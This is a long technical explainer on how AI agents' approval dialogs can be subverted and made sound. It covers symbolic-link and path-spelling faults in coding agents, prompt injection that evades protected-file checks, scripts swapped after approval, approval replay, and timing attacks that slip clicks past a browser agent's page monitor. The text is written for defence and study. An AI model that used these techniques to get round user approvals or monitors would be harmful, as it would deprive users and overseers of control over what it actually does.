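Amazon fixed the fault in the language server, a background program that its plugins for several code editors share. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes the fault as a missing check on links that lead outside the workspace. It does not mention whether the agent writes to a file before or after asking the user, so the fix may block writes through those links but still leave users with only an "Undo" option after a write, rather than a chance to approve it first.

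Accounts of Cursor's fault disagree. Wiz describes a user who clicks "Accept" on a change labelled with the link's name. *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, the entry in the US vulnerability database (NVD), describes a write without approval under the same CVE number. Cursor resolved each path to check that it was inside the workspace, but if resolution failed, which an attacker could cause deliberately, it used the unresolved path and wrote the file anyway. The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) credits the discovery to a different company, Cato AI Labs, and dates version 3.0 to 2 April, whereas Wiz's timeline dates the fix to 5 June. All three identify version 3.0 as the fixed release.

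Wiz listed Windsurf and Augment as unrepaired in July. Windsurf had by then become Devin Desktop, and its release notes (Devin, 2026) list a fix on 1 August for its newer agent, Devin Local. Four of that agent's editing tools no longer write through symbolic links, so an approved edit cannot end up in an unexpected file. The notes list no such fix for the older agent, Cascade, which the company removed on 8 September. It is safest to assume that old versions with Cascade still have the fault.

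The fix covers editing tools, but it is unclear from the notes whether a shell command can still write through a link. Since 23 October, Devin Desktop has applied agents' edits to files by default without first marking them for review in the editor, though users can turn the marking back on. The block on following links is therefore an important protection when an edit runs without a permission prompt.

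It is less clear whether Augment checks where a link leads. Its command-line tool has required approval for saving to sensitive paths since 30 July, according to Augment Code's *Auggie CLI 0.34.0 Release Notes* (2026). Its plugins for two families of code editors have asked before reading sensitive files, such as private keys, since 14 September, according to Augment Code's *What's New* (2026). Both changes address the kind of harm Wiz demonstrated, but neither entry mentions links, nor do the August entries collected in Releasebot's *Augment Code Release Notes* (2026). A check on the resolved target will catch both of the cases Wiz showed, whereas a check on the name the agent supplies will let through a link with a harmless name. A buyer could ask Augment which of the two it checks.

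### The dispute over consent

Anthropic rejected Wiz's report and closed the ticket on 15 February 2026, a day after receiving it. It replied that the case "falls outside our current threat model", because the user must confirm that they trust a folder before Claude Code starts working there, and then approves the particular edit. On this view, a user who makes both decisions has consented to the result.

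Wiz calls the position coherent but argues that consent needs accurate information. A user who sees the name of a settings file cannot make a meaningful decision about a write to the login list. Wiz does not claim a definitive answer, although it notes that the "majority of vendors" chose to fix the problem. When Wiz published, three of the six vendors had done so.

The two companies' version numbers also conflict. On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that the link warning in Claude Code's edit dialog had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report, after an internal security review. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, and it did not change that listing when it added Anthropic's statement to the post. Wiz also says that versions from 2.1.173 onward resolve links and warn users before writing to sensitive files.

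SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* identifies Wiz as a Google company. Google makes one of the six tools and competes with the other five vendors, which is a reason to read Wiz's comments on the vendors' conduct with some care. Google's ownership of Wiz has little bearing on the technical findings, which AWS confirmed for its own product.

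Anthropic's argument has some merit. A developer who trusts a malicious project will often build or test it, which runs the project's code with the developer's own permissions, so the attacker may gain little from the link. But this argument concerns how much extra harm the link does, and the dialog is still inaccurate. Weng's second condition requires a description to show any write outside the workspace, so a dialog that omits one has a summary mismatch even if the user clicks to approve the action.

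Trust in a folder is also a poor basis for consent to changes elsewhere. The user's trust applies to the project's files, which do not include the login list. AWS took a stricter view of its own product. The other fault in its bulletin, CVE-2026-12957, let commands in a project's configuration run automatically. AWS treated it as a vulnerability and fixed it, even though the commands ran only after the user had chosen to trust the workspace.

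Two other Claude Code faults suggest that Anthropic's disagreement with Wiz is limited to cases where someone in a trusted folder clicked "yes". Before version 2.1.64, a program confined to the sandbox could create a link to a location outside the workspace, and Claude Code's main process, which was not confined, would later write through it without asking. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-39861* rates that fault critical. In the other, Claude Code could read a file the user had forbidden it to read by using a link with a different name. GitLab lists this fault as CVE-2026-25724, and users with automatic updates received the fix. The user had approved nothing in the first case and had explicitly refused in the second.

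Claude Code now shows users more and asks them more often. Since version 2.1.160, it asks before writing to files that can run code, such as shell startup files, even when the user has chosen to accept edits automatically (Anthropic, 2026). The only exception is a mode that bypasses all permission checks.

### Several names for one file

Like a symbolic link, an alternative spelling of a path can hide which file it refers to. Windows, for example, accepts several spellings of the same path. Cursor required human approval before an agent could overwrite certain protected files, but in versions up to 1.7.44 an attacker could bypass this requirement with prompt injection and an alternative spelling. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-64108* lists version 2.0 as the fixed release. A list of protected names is only useful if the software converts every path to canonical form before checking it against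 the list.

Hard links are more difficult because they have no target to follow. A hard link is a second name for the same stored file, with equal status to the first, so a check for symbolic links will not find it. An advisory reproduced by GCVE describes this failure in ONNX, a widely used format for machine-learning models, whose loading code checked for symbolic links but missed hard links. Software can detect hard links by checking how many names the operating system records for a file, or by comparing the internal number that identifies the file on the disk. Git does not store hard links, so a downloaded project is an unlikely source of them, but a program already running on the computer can create one.

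Names can also mislead by accident. A developer may have several projects open, each with a file called "config". Until a fix on 25 November 2026, Devin Desktop could open a file from an unrelated project when a path was ambiguous in this way. It now leaves the path as written. A confirmation flow should ask which file the agent means when a name matches more than one.

### From the name to the write

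Wiz recommends resolving links before displaying a prompt, warning when the result is outside the workspace, and never writing before the user authorizes it. The other faults in this section supply several details. For a file, the whole procedure is:

1. **Resolve the name.** The software follows every link in the path, including links that stand in for folders. If the file does not exist yet, it resolves the folder that will contain it. If resolution fails, the software stops and reports the failure. Cursor's fallback to the original path, as NVD describes it, shows the danger of carrying on.
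2. **Compare the target with the permitted area.** The software applies both the workspace boundary and the user's "never" rules to the resolved target. It has to compare complete folder names, because a folder called "shop-backup" is not inside one called "shop", even though the text begins the same way.
3. **Show the target.** The resolved location comes first in the dialog, with the agent's name for it alongside. A write outside the project should look clearly different from a routine edit and include the consequence in plain words, such as "This changes who can log in to your computer."
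4. **Wait for the answer.** The software keeps the proposed change in memory or in a separate copy until the user approves it. "Reject" then means that the real file never changed.
5. **Write to the target shown.** The executor receives the resolved target from the approval record and does not look up the agent's original name again. A target that someone alters after the dialog has shown it correctly needs the further checks in the next section.

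A simpler policy is to refuse all writes through links, as Devin Local's editing tools do. The approver then doesn't have to make a technical judgment, and the policy works even for people who approve without reading. It inconveniences users who rely on links for legitimate purposes, but they can still make the change if the agent proposes an edit to the real file by its own name, which then goes through the ordinary location check. For most coding agents this seems the better default, given how few dangerous commands the testers in Anthropic's study refused.

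### Payees, contacts and web addresses

The same procedure applies to other kinds of names, but the identifier to look up differs, and the software cannot always find it in advance.

| Name | What it may lead to | What to resolve, show and keep |
|---|---|---|
| Saved payee | An account that someone has changed or added | The full account number, and whether the owner has paid it before |
| Email contact or alias | Another person, or a whole mailing list | The full email address and, for a list, its current members |
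| Web address | A different site, through a redirect | The complete site name at each stage |
| Familiar-looking account number | Another account with similar digits | The whole number, compared by software with the saved one |

A payee's name is weak evidence of where money will go. Between 2013 and 2015, according to US prosecutors, a Lithuanian man named Evaldas Rimasauskas obtained more than $100 million from two American internet companies by impersonating one of their suppliers. He had registered a company in Latvia under the supplier's name and opened bank accounts for it. The two American companies paid forged invoices, and the money went to those accounts instead of the supplier's.

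The name checks in the European payment reform would not catch this case, because the payee's name matches the account holder's name. A useful check would compare the account number with the one the supplier gave at the start of the business relationship. In the running example, the dialog for the 480-euro payment should show the full account number and, if true, the sentence "You have never paid this account before." A person can act on that warning without remembering a twenty-digit number.

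Showing part of an account number invites a different fraud. Cryptocurrency addresses are long strings of characters, and many people check only the beginning and the end. Fraudsters create addresses that match a familiar one at both ends and get them into the victim's transaction history, where the victim may later copy one by mistake. In May 2024, one holder sent about $68 million in a bitcoin-based token to such an address, although the thief later returned most of it. A confirmation dialog that shortens the address hides the characters that differ. The software should compare the entire address with a saved one and report the result, because people compare long strings badly even when the strings are shown in full.

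Neither case involved an AI agent, but an agent that finds a payee by name or copies an account number from past transactions could make the same mistakes and then confidently describe the payment.

The sender's software cannot always identify the people behind an email contact, a problem that does not arise with files. It can turn "Anna" into a full address and often list the members of a group in the sender's organisation. But it usually cannot discover who receives mail sent to an outside address such as "accounts@", or whether that mailbox forwards it to someone else. The dialog should show the full address and indicate when the recipients are unknown, following Weng's rule for commands that the software cannot analyse. The approver may then prefer to send a sensitive attachment to a particular person.

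A web address may lead to a redirect, which is a reply from one site that sends the visitor to another. Link-shortening services work this way. The only sure way to find the destination is to contact the first site, but that request can itself do harm because the address may contain private information. The software therefore has to get approval for the first site before contacting it. It should then turn off automatic redirects and treat each new site as a new destination, either checking it against the permitted list or asking the user. A visit to a public page hardly needs this much care, but an upload does, because a redirect can send the same file to a site that the approver never saw.

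The dialog must also show the site name in a form that exposes imitations. Some letters in other alphabets look the same as Latin ones, and an attacker can put a trusted company's name at the front of a longer address that belongs to someone else. The dialog should emphasise the part of the address that identifies the owner and show unusual letters in their encoded form. The approval record should keep that exact site name, since a label such as "the supplier's website" could also be applied to an imitation.

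## Tying the approval to the content that runs

Even when the executor opens the file named in the dialog, it can run something the approver never agreed to if the file's contents changed after approval. OpenClaw had this fault until March 2026. When an agent asked to run a script, the approver saw the command and agreed to it. Anyone able to write to the script, including the agent, could then replace its contents before the executor ran it. OpenClaw compared the command with the approved one, but the command contained only the script's name, so the two still matched. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) classifies the fault as a TOCTOU race and rates its severity 6.3 out of 10.

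### What OpenClaw's approvals left out

The repair took several attempts. On 7 March the developers made OpenClaw record the contents of scripts in shell and a few other languages when it created the approval. A day later, a maintainer noticed that this did not cover scripts run with Bun and Deno, two programs that run JavaScript. Version 2026.3.8 added support for both on 9 March, and OpenClaw refused to run any of these scripts if the file had changed since approval.

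That fix worked only for programs on OpenClaw's list, although the advisory calls it complete. OSV's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53*, an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, describes the same rewriting fault with two script runners missing from the list. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-27159* (2026) describes the general case, in which OpenClaw granted an approval even when it could not identify the single file a command would run. Version 2026.3.11 fixed this. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the software now creates an approval only if it can identify exactly one file to bind. This rule is sounder than a list of known runners because new runners keep appearing.

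Script contents were only one of the things that could change under an OpenClaw approval that spring:

| What the approval did not cover | What could happen afterwards | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | An approval for one connected machine worked on another | 2026.2.23 |
| Environment settings | The same command ran with different settings | 2026.2.26 |
| The program behind a short name | The name led to a different program | 2026.3.1 |
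| The contents of a script | The same command ran new code | 2026.3.8 |
| Scripts whose runner OpenClaw did not recognise | The same command ran new code | 2026.3.11 |

OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* covers the first of these, and OSV's *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* (2026) covers the second. Environment settings are named values that a program reads when it starts, and some of them tell it to start other programs. The second advisory adds that most people running OpenClaw alone on their own computer did not depend on the affected feature. GitLab's *GHSA-q399-23r3-hfx4* (2026) covers the third fault, where the operating system searched a list of folders for a program by name, such as "tr", and the result could change after approval. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25128* (2026) explains that OpenClaw now records the program's full location.

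### Binding a payment

The 480-euro payment illustrates the usual method of binding. The owner approves it at 9:00 and the executor sends it at 9:20.

1. **Write the payment in canonical form.** The software puts the fields in alphabetical order, removes optional spaces and writes the amount as a whole number of cents. The result might be `{"account":"AT611904300234573201","action":"pay","amount_cents":48000,"currency":"EUR","reference":"Invoice 2071"}`. Kodathala and colleagues use a public standard for this step, RFC 8785, which fixes one way of writing any piece of structured data.
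2. **Hash the text.** A hash function called SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of 64 characters.
3. **Store the approval record.** When the owner says yes, the software stores the fingerprint with an expiry time of 9:30 and a number that it will accept only once.
4. **Recompute at execution.** At 9:20 the executor writes the pending payment in canonical form again, hashes it and compares the two fingerprints. It also checks that the approval has not expired and that nobody has used the number.
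5. **Mark the number as used, then send.** The check and the marking have to happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise two copies of the executor could both find the number unused and both pay.

If someone changes a digit of the account number at 9:10, or if the amount changes from 480 euros to 4,800, the fingerprints differ and the executor blocks the payment.

Suppose the payment includes a copy of the invoice as an attached file. If the canonical text contains only the name "invoice.pdf", another document with that name will go out under the same approval, which is another form of the OpenClaw script fault. The software should hash the file and include its fingerprint in the canonical text, so that replacing the invoice also changes the payment's fingerprint.

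Weng tested this kind of binding on three swapped actions, and the prototype refused all three. Weng calls this a demonstration that the code is correct, since two different actions have different hashes by design. Most real faults come from mistakes in the canonical form or from changes the software makes later.

A canonical form that discards too much makes different actions look alike, as when OpenClaw trimmed the spaces around program names. One that allows too much variation causes needless refusals. Kodathala and colleagues found a mild case of the second problem in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which otherwise did best of the outside designs they tested. The toolkit writes decimal numbers the way Python does, so a checker written in another language would compute a different fingerprint for three of the five decimals they tried. It would reject valid approvals but let nothing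 harmful through. Writing amounts in whole cents avoids this mismatch.

Software can also undermine an approval by rewriting the command afterwards, so all rewriting has to finish before the approval dialog opens. GitLab's *GHSA-h3rm-6x7g-882f* (2026) describes a fault in OpenClaw 2026.3.1, where a step its developers had added for extra safety rewrote some approved commands, and the rewritten command could run a different script from the one approved. GitLab's *GHSA-2j8v-hwgc-x698* (2026) describes a related fault, in which OpenClaw approved one form of a command and then built another for execution. NVD's *CVE-2026-53822* lists version 2026.5.18 as the first without this second fault.

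The simplest protection is to execute a stored copy of the approved action, as Kodathala and colleagues' gateway does. OpenClaw now does this for commands that it forwards to another machine. It prepares a plan, stores it with the approval and runs the stored plan. If the caller has meanwhile changed the command, folder or session, OpenClaw rejects the run. Executing the stored copy would be safe even without that check, but a mismatch is worth reporting because it may be the first sign of tampering.

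### How common binding is

Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, the software packages that developers use to build agents. They could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, including the one in OpenAI's Agents SDK, which rejects a paused action if its details differ when it resumes. Four failed, including those in LangGraph and Agno, which execute whatever details are in the saved conversation when the action resumes, so someone who can edit the conversation can change the action after approval. Google's ADK rejected every altered confirmation sent through its normal interface but did not reject a change made directly in its database.

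The Google result matters for anyone storing fingerprints because a program that can write to the approval database can replace both the payment and its fingerprint, and the two will match. The record has to be stored where the agent cannot write, or carry a code computed with a secret key the agent does not have. A signature from the approver's own device, which a later section covers, gives stronger protection.

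The audit tested each package's built-in approval step, and a careful developer can add what that step lacks. A version number alone does not reliably show whether someone has done so. A published report listed Agno versions up to 3.0.9 as vulnerable to substitution after approval, and Kodathala and colleagues reproduced the substitution in version 3.1.3, the latest they tested.

### Making sure an approval works once

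Five of the runtimes in the audit executed an action twice after someone restored an earlier saved state, in which the approval was still unused, and resumed from it. OpenAI's package was among the five, although it had passed the binding test. The list of used numbers therefore has to be stored separately from the agent's saved state and survive a restart. A test can easily miss this problem. In the 2026 paper *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, the software rejected all 452 reused approval tokens, but each reuse came immediately after the first use and within the same running program.

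If the executor marks the number as used before it sends the payment, the approval is used up even if the payment fails or the bank's reply is lost. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agent permissions, takes this approach, so a failed call still uses up its permit. The paper proves that, within one task, every protected call uses a permit that has not been used before and that covers exactly that operation and those details. The drawback is that the owner may have to approve the payment again after a network fault.

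That second approval can cause a double payment. Suppose the bank sent the 480 euros but its reply never arrived. The agent asks again, the owner agrees, and the new approval has a new number, so every check passes. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) calls this semantic replay and proposes tracking the action as well as the approval. Each action gets an identity made from the user, the operation, its details and its target, along with a limit on how many times it may happen. In this case, the software would record that a payment for invoice 2071 may already have gone out and check with the bank before asking the owner again.

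OpenClaw treats a request as refused if nobody answers it within a set time, 30 minutes by default. This limits the wait for an answer, but the time between approval and execution needs its own limit, which should be short for actions whose circumstances change quickly.

### What a fingerprint of the command leaves out

An agent can run exactly the command the user approved and still save changes the user did not approve. Wang tested this with the example from the first section, in which a script in a code repository adds unapproved edits every time the developer saves a set of changes. Claude Code included the unapproved edits in 9 of 20 runs (45%). Wang had planted the script, so this rate does not predict how often the problem occurs in ordinary projects. With 20 runs, the true rate for this set-up could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 66%.

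Wang then built an approval token that covers the user, the agent, the session, the tool, the command, the permitted scope and an expiry time. In a replay of the nine runs, the token would have stopped one, in which the agent had added a second command to the approved one. In the other eight, every field matched. Adding a hash of the repository's script would not have helped if the script was there before the approval and never changed. The token did not cover which files the command would save, and a confirmation flow can tie an approval only to details it has already worked out and shown to the user.

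If inputs can change after approval, the software can copy the content and use the copy, hash the content and refuse to act if it differs, hold the content fixed until the action finishes, or check a condition when the action runs.

| Input | Copy it | Hash it | Hold it fixed | Check a condition at execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | Run a private copy; files it loads need copying too | Refuse if any byte differs | Make the file read-only, which may block other work | Weak, since no short test shows that code is safe |
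| Downloaded code | Download it before asking, then run that copy | Refuse a download with a different fingerprint | Request an exact version and trust the publisher not to replace it | A publisher's signature identifies the source, not the version approved |
| Environment settings | Start the program with only the recorded settings | Refuse if the settings differ | Hard on a machine that other programs share | Confirm that a program's name still leads to the same place |
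| Prices and balances on a server | Useful only as a record of what the approver saw | Refuses after harmless changes | Ask the seller to reserve the price, or the bank the money | "Charge at most 480 euros", enforced by the server |

Copying suits a single script, because the executor runs the same bytes that the approver could have inspected. It fails if the script loads other files, since the copy will load whatever those files contain when it runs. Hashing can fail if the software checks a file's hash and then reopens the file to run it, because someone can change the file in between. The software should read the file once, then hash and run what it read.

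OpenClaw ties an approval to one file and describes this as a best effort. It rejects approvals for commands that load several files or run a script defined in a project's package settings. Its documentation recommends running such commands in a sandbox or on a separate machine, or granting a standing permission if the user accepts the wider risk. The sandbox seems better, because many developers run their project's tests through package scripts dozens of times a day, and a standing permission removes the check that rejecting those approvals is meant to preserve.

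Downloaded code is the clearest case for acting before the dialog opens. If the approved command downloads a program from a website and runs it, the website's owner can change the program after the approval or serve different versions to different visitors. The software can instead download the program first, without running it, then hash it and show it to the user. The download may need separate approval, for the reasons given earlier about contacting unknown sites.

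An approval that depends on a price or balance needs a condition, such as the account being able to cover 480 euros. A fingerprint of the balance would cancel approvals for no reason, because the balance changes with every incoming payment. The bank has to check the condition in the same step as the payment. If the executor asks for the balance and then pays, the balance can change in between. The supplier's entry in the company's records can work in a similar way. If each edit gives the entry a new version number, the owner's approval can refer to version 12, and the payment software can refuse to pay if the entry has reached version 13.

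### TOCTOU-Bench

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), the best-known measurement of TOCTOU gaps in agents, covers cases where an agent checks something with one tool and relies on the result when it uses the next. No person approves anything in these tasks, so the results do not show how often an approved action changes before execution, but they do show how hard it is to find TOCTOU gaps automatically.

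Lilienthal and Hong started from 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, office and Slack environments. They removed the prompt injection tasks and those that needed only one tool call, which left 66. For each task they examined the correct sequence of tool calls by hand and asked whether a later call relied on something that could have changed since an earlier call read it. They found such a gap in 56 of the 66. They then tested three countermeasures with GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

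- **Prompt rewriting** rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53, and no safe plan became vulnerable.
- **State integrity monitoring** looks for risky pairs of tool calls. GPT-4o labelled every possible pair in advance, using only the tools' descriptions. During a task, the monitor halts the agent before it completes a risky pair and alerts the user. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's own solutions and 14% of those in the agent's real plans.
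- **Tool fusing** joins a risky pair into one tool, so that the model does not stop to think between the two calls. In the Slack tasks, the average gap shrank from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks out of 66. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans that Lilienthal and Hong found by hand. A likely explanation is that it counts only what the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 plans is about 12% of the 66 tasks. If so, most of the vulnerable runs were left out of the count both before and after the three were added.

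Tool fusing gave the strongest result, but it does not fit a confirmation flow well. Software cannot fuse the lookup of an account number with the payment if a person has to approve the payment in between, and people take far longer than 1.70 seconds to do so. It can still fuse the steps after the approval by making the final comparison and the payment a single operation.

There is little later work on the subject. A July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers on TOCTOU gaps in agents, Lilienthal and Hong's and *Atomicity for Agents*, which covers browser agents. A newer paper that cites Lilienthal and Hong, *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), studies the precision of guards that check for outdated information just before an agent commits an action. As its title implies, a guard that refuses after every change will also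 block harmless actions.

### Approvals that last

An "always allow" rule may stay in force for months, much longer than a twenty-minute gap between approval and execution. Almost anything the rule refers to can change in that time.

Cursor had a fault of this kind in 2025. It can start outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A configuration file in the project gives each tool's name and the command that starts it. Cursor showed the developer this configuration and asked for approval once, but tied the approval only to the name. A colleague, or an attacker with access to the shared project, could later put a different command under the same name, and Cursor would run it without asking again whenever the developer opened the project. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), three researchers at the security company Check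 Point, found the fault, CVE-2025-54136, and described it in *CVE-2025-54136*. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), it affected versions up to 1.2.4.

Check Point reported the fault on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the fault, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to the configuration, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt. This ties the approval to the configuration's contents but not necessarily to the tool, because a configuration that starts a program by name will also start later versions of that program.

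When a developer chose "allow always" for a command that ran inside a wrapper, OpenClaw could save the approval for the wrapper, which let any other command inside it run without a prompt. OSV's *GHSA-6j27-pc5c-m8w8* gives 2026.2.22 as the planned release for the fix. OSV's *GHSA-6pfc-6m7w-m8fx* (2026) records that the same fault turned up in March with a wrapper that OpenClaw did not recognise. OpenClaw now saves the approval for the inner program instead, and saves nothing if it cannot confidently identify that program.

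A saved rule can still cover more than the user had in mind. OpenClaw's documentation gives an example of a rule that lets Python run only a file called "safe.py". The fields it lists for such a rule don't include the file's contents, so the rule appears to still apply after someone edits the file. Rules in Claude Code can also remain in force after the session in which the user created them, and Wang points out that its "always allow" rules don't record which session that was. Claude Code also let a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task, act on a permission given to the main agent. OpenClaw keeps a separate list of rules for each agent.

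Kodathala and colleagues propose a stricter form of lasting approval. Each later action must match every detail the user approved, except those the approval explicitly leaves open within a limit. The approval also has a maximum number of uses and an end date. The owner's rule in the running example, "all payments to this supplier under 500 euros", would name the supplier's account number and leave only the amount and the invoice reference open. It might allow one payment a month until the end of the year. If the account number in the supplier's entry changes in March, the next payment needs a fresh approval, even though the supplier's name and the amount still fit the rule.

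### When a change should require a new approval

An agent needs a new approval when something changes that the approver relied on or would have wanted to know about. For a payment, this includes a change to the account, payee or currency, or an increase in the amount. For a command, it includes a change to the code, the program that runs it, the machine or any setting that affects what the code does. For a trusted tool, it includes a change to the command that starts it, the place it sends data or the permissions it asks for. A change in circumstances can matter as much, such as when the company blocks the supplier after the owner has approved the payment.

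The software need not prompt the approver again if a change disappears in canonical form or stays within a limit the approver set. A traveller is unlikely to object if the price of a train ticket falls from 80 euros to 75 after approval, but a drop in the supplier's payment from 480 euros to 450 may leave part of the invoice unpaid. The software should allow a lower payment only if the approval was for "up to 480 euros".

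Cursor asks again after any change, even a space. That rule suits tool configurations, which rarely change and can start any program, but it would work badly for scripts under development. A coding agent may edit a test script twenty times in an hour, and a developer prompted after every edit would soon start approving without looking. A sandbox lets the agent run unfinished scripts without asking, so the flow can prompt only when a script leaves the sandbox.

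When the software asks again, it should show what changed. If the second dialog looks just like the first, the owner may assume that the first click failed. The dialog could say "The account number has changed since you approved this payment at 9:00" and show the old and new numbers side by side, which gives the owner a reason to stop and phone the supplier.

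## Rechecking a web page before the agent clicks

Binding does not fully protect a payment that the agent makes by clicking through a website. With each click, the agent tells the browser only to press a particular spot or element, so if the page changes after the agent observes it, the click can still do something else.

### Why the agent sees an old page

A browser agent repeatedly captures the page, has a language model choose the next action, and uses automation software to perform that action on the live page. According to *Atomicity for Agents*, the model typically takes 5 to 15 seconds per step. Meanwhile, adverts load, carousels turn and prices refresh. The browser treats the agent's clicks and keystrokes like any other input, and the web has no standard way for an outside program to pause a page while the model decides what to do.

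The Forbes homepage, for example, first displays its articles, then loads an advert that partly covers the spot the agent has chosen to click. The click lands on the advert and takes the agent to the advertiser's page. A person would probably see the advert appear and avoid it.

*Atomicity for Agents* defines the problem with two page states: *s_c*, the page when the agent checked it, and *s_u*, the page when the agent uses what it learned. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the element or value that action *a* refers to on page *s*. The agent is vulnerable when

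*s_c* ≠ *s_u* and Bind(*a*, *s_c*) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s_u*).

A click becomes unsafe when the page changes so that the same action now refers to something else. A ticking clock in the corner changes the page but not what the click refers to, so the click is still safe. Software can easily detect that a page has changed, but it is much harder to tell whether the change affects the action.

### Moved buttons, changed prices and expired codes

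The paper divides these changes into three kinds.

An agent decides to click "Continue Reading". Before it clicks, a subscription pop-up appears with "Subscribe Now" in the same place, so the click starts a subscription.

A value on the page can change between the agent's decision and its click. Suppose a user tells the agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent sees a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before it clicks. The purchase button has the same position and label, so the agent clicks the right button but buys a ticket over the user's limit. To cover this case, Bind must include the price that justified the click as well as the button.

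An agent may read a one-time login code but submit it after it has expired, so the server rejects it. An agent that simply tries again may be late every time, and repeated failures can lock the user out, even though they don't cause a mistaken purchase.

### Ten agents on changing pages

The researchers built a benchmark called DynWeb to test agents on such changes. It has nine constructed pages: three with interface changes, four with changing values and two with something that expires. Each page changes on a fixed schedule, and each task has a clear test of success. The researchers also added five cases on real sites: rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, live prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and a Google Sheets document that several people were editing.

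They ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases. All ten failed every case with a changing value or an expiring code. Seven also failed all five interface cases, while Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use passed all five.

The results are this uniform partly because the test's constructed pages change while the agent is likely to be planning, so an agent that never rechecks the page will almost always fail. The test therefore shows that these agents lacked an adequate check, but not how often ordinary websites cause mistakes. Some of the real cases are also strict. An agent failed the Yahoo Finance case if it reported an Apple share price that had since changed, though an outdated price matters much more to someone placing a trade than to someone who is curious.

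### Clicking a position or an element

The agents split on interface changes because they click in different ways. An agent that clicks by coordinates sends the browser a position on the screen, such as 640 pixels across and 378 down, and the browser clicks whatever is there when the command arrives. An agent that clicks by element specifies an item in the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's live record of everything on the page. If a banner pushes the button down, the click still lands on it. If the button disappears, the action usually fails rather than clicking something else.

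Reading the page's structure gives an agent this protection only if the agent also clicks by element. Midscene, one of the ten, reads the structure but clicks by coordinates, and it failed every interface case. In the running example, a banner that moves the bank's list of payees down one row would make Midscene click the wrong payee, but probably not Browser-Use.

Clicking by element cannot stop the agent from buying the 700-dollar ticket, because the purchase button is the same element at either price. It also doesn't help with an expired code, because the agent types the old code into the correct field.

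### Watching the page while the agent plans

The defence in *Atomicity for Agents* uses two standard browser functions to record changes to the page. It works as follows:

1. **Start recording when the agent captures the page.** MutationObserver records elements that appear or disappear, changes to text, and changes to properties that affect use, such as a link's address or whether a button is disabled. It skips cosmetic changes such as a new background colour. ResizeObserver records changes in the size of visible elements, which can reveal a shift in layout that leaves the DOM unchanged.
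2. **Keep recording while the model plans.** The monitor runs alongside the model, so the agent doesn't have to wait for it.
3. **Look at the record immediately before the action.** If the record is empty, the agent acts.
4. **Stop if the record contains a change.** The software cancels the action and tells the user that the page has changed.

The researchers added this monitor to a sample agent published by OpenAI that had failed all 14 cases. They ran each case ten times and counted it as a failure if the agent acted on outdated information even once. With the monitor, the agent failed none of the cases. Adding a warning about page updates to the agent's instructions made no measurable difference. A warning cannot help much if the page changes after the model has chosen its action.

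A failure rate of zero means that the agent never took the outdated action, but it may still not have completed the task. Stopping is the right result for the 700-dollar ticket, but a user whose login code has expired still needs a new one.

The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. It leaves a window of about 0.13 seconds between the last check of the record and the click, because the automation software sends the two as separate commands. The researchers estimated an attacker's chance of hitting that window with a single well-timed change. If planning times are spread evenly over a range of length *L*, and the window *w* is shorter than that range, that chance is at most *w*/*L*. They observed planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, which gives a maximum of 0.13/5, or 2.6%.

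In actual attacks, changing the page at a fixed 13 seconds succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials, and changing it at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds succeeded in 3 of 1,000. The formula predicts up to 26 per 1,000, so real planning times evidently do not follow the simple model. An attacker can't improve the odds by changing the page continually, because any change recorded before the final look stops the click. But a malicious site can try again at the agent's next step, and even a 0.2% chance is too high if the click sends a large payment.

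The monitor also does not watch frames embedded from other sites. Many shops embed a card form from a payment company's site, so the monitor would not record changes inside that form.

### A check inside the browser

A browser can recheck the page closer to the moment of action than an outside program can. Just before the browser's own agent acts, Chromium (2025), the open-source code behind Google Chrome, compares the live page with the agent's last observation. According to a comment in the code, this check is synchronous, meaning that the browser goes directly from the check to the action, with no chance for the page to change in between.

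When an agent clicks by coordinates, Chromium checks whether the element now at that position is the one the agent observed there. When the agent clicks by element, Chromium checks whether something else covers the point where the click will land. If it finds a different element or an obstruction, it can refuse the click, but only if a particular feature setting is on. With the setting off, it logs the problem and lets the click go ahead.

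This check does not compare text, so it passes a purchase button even if the ticket price has changed from 500 to 700 dollars. The monitor in *Atomicity for Agents* covers more and would record the new price, but this check should cause fewer needless stops.

Chromium has an error code for when a page changes after the user selects a saved password but before the browser fills it in. The login attempt fails, which is sensible because the user chose that password for the page they saw.

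### How often harmless updates would stop the agent

*Atomicity for Agents* acknowledges that refreshed adverts and other harmless changes can trigger the monitor, but does not measure how often. On some pages, such changes would trigger it at nearly every step. A share price on Yahoo Finance changes every few seconds during trading hours, so an agent that plans for ten seconds would almost always find a change in the record.

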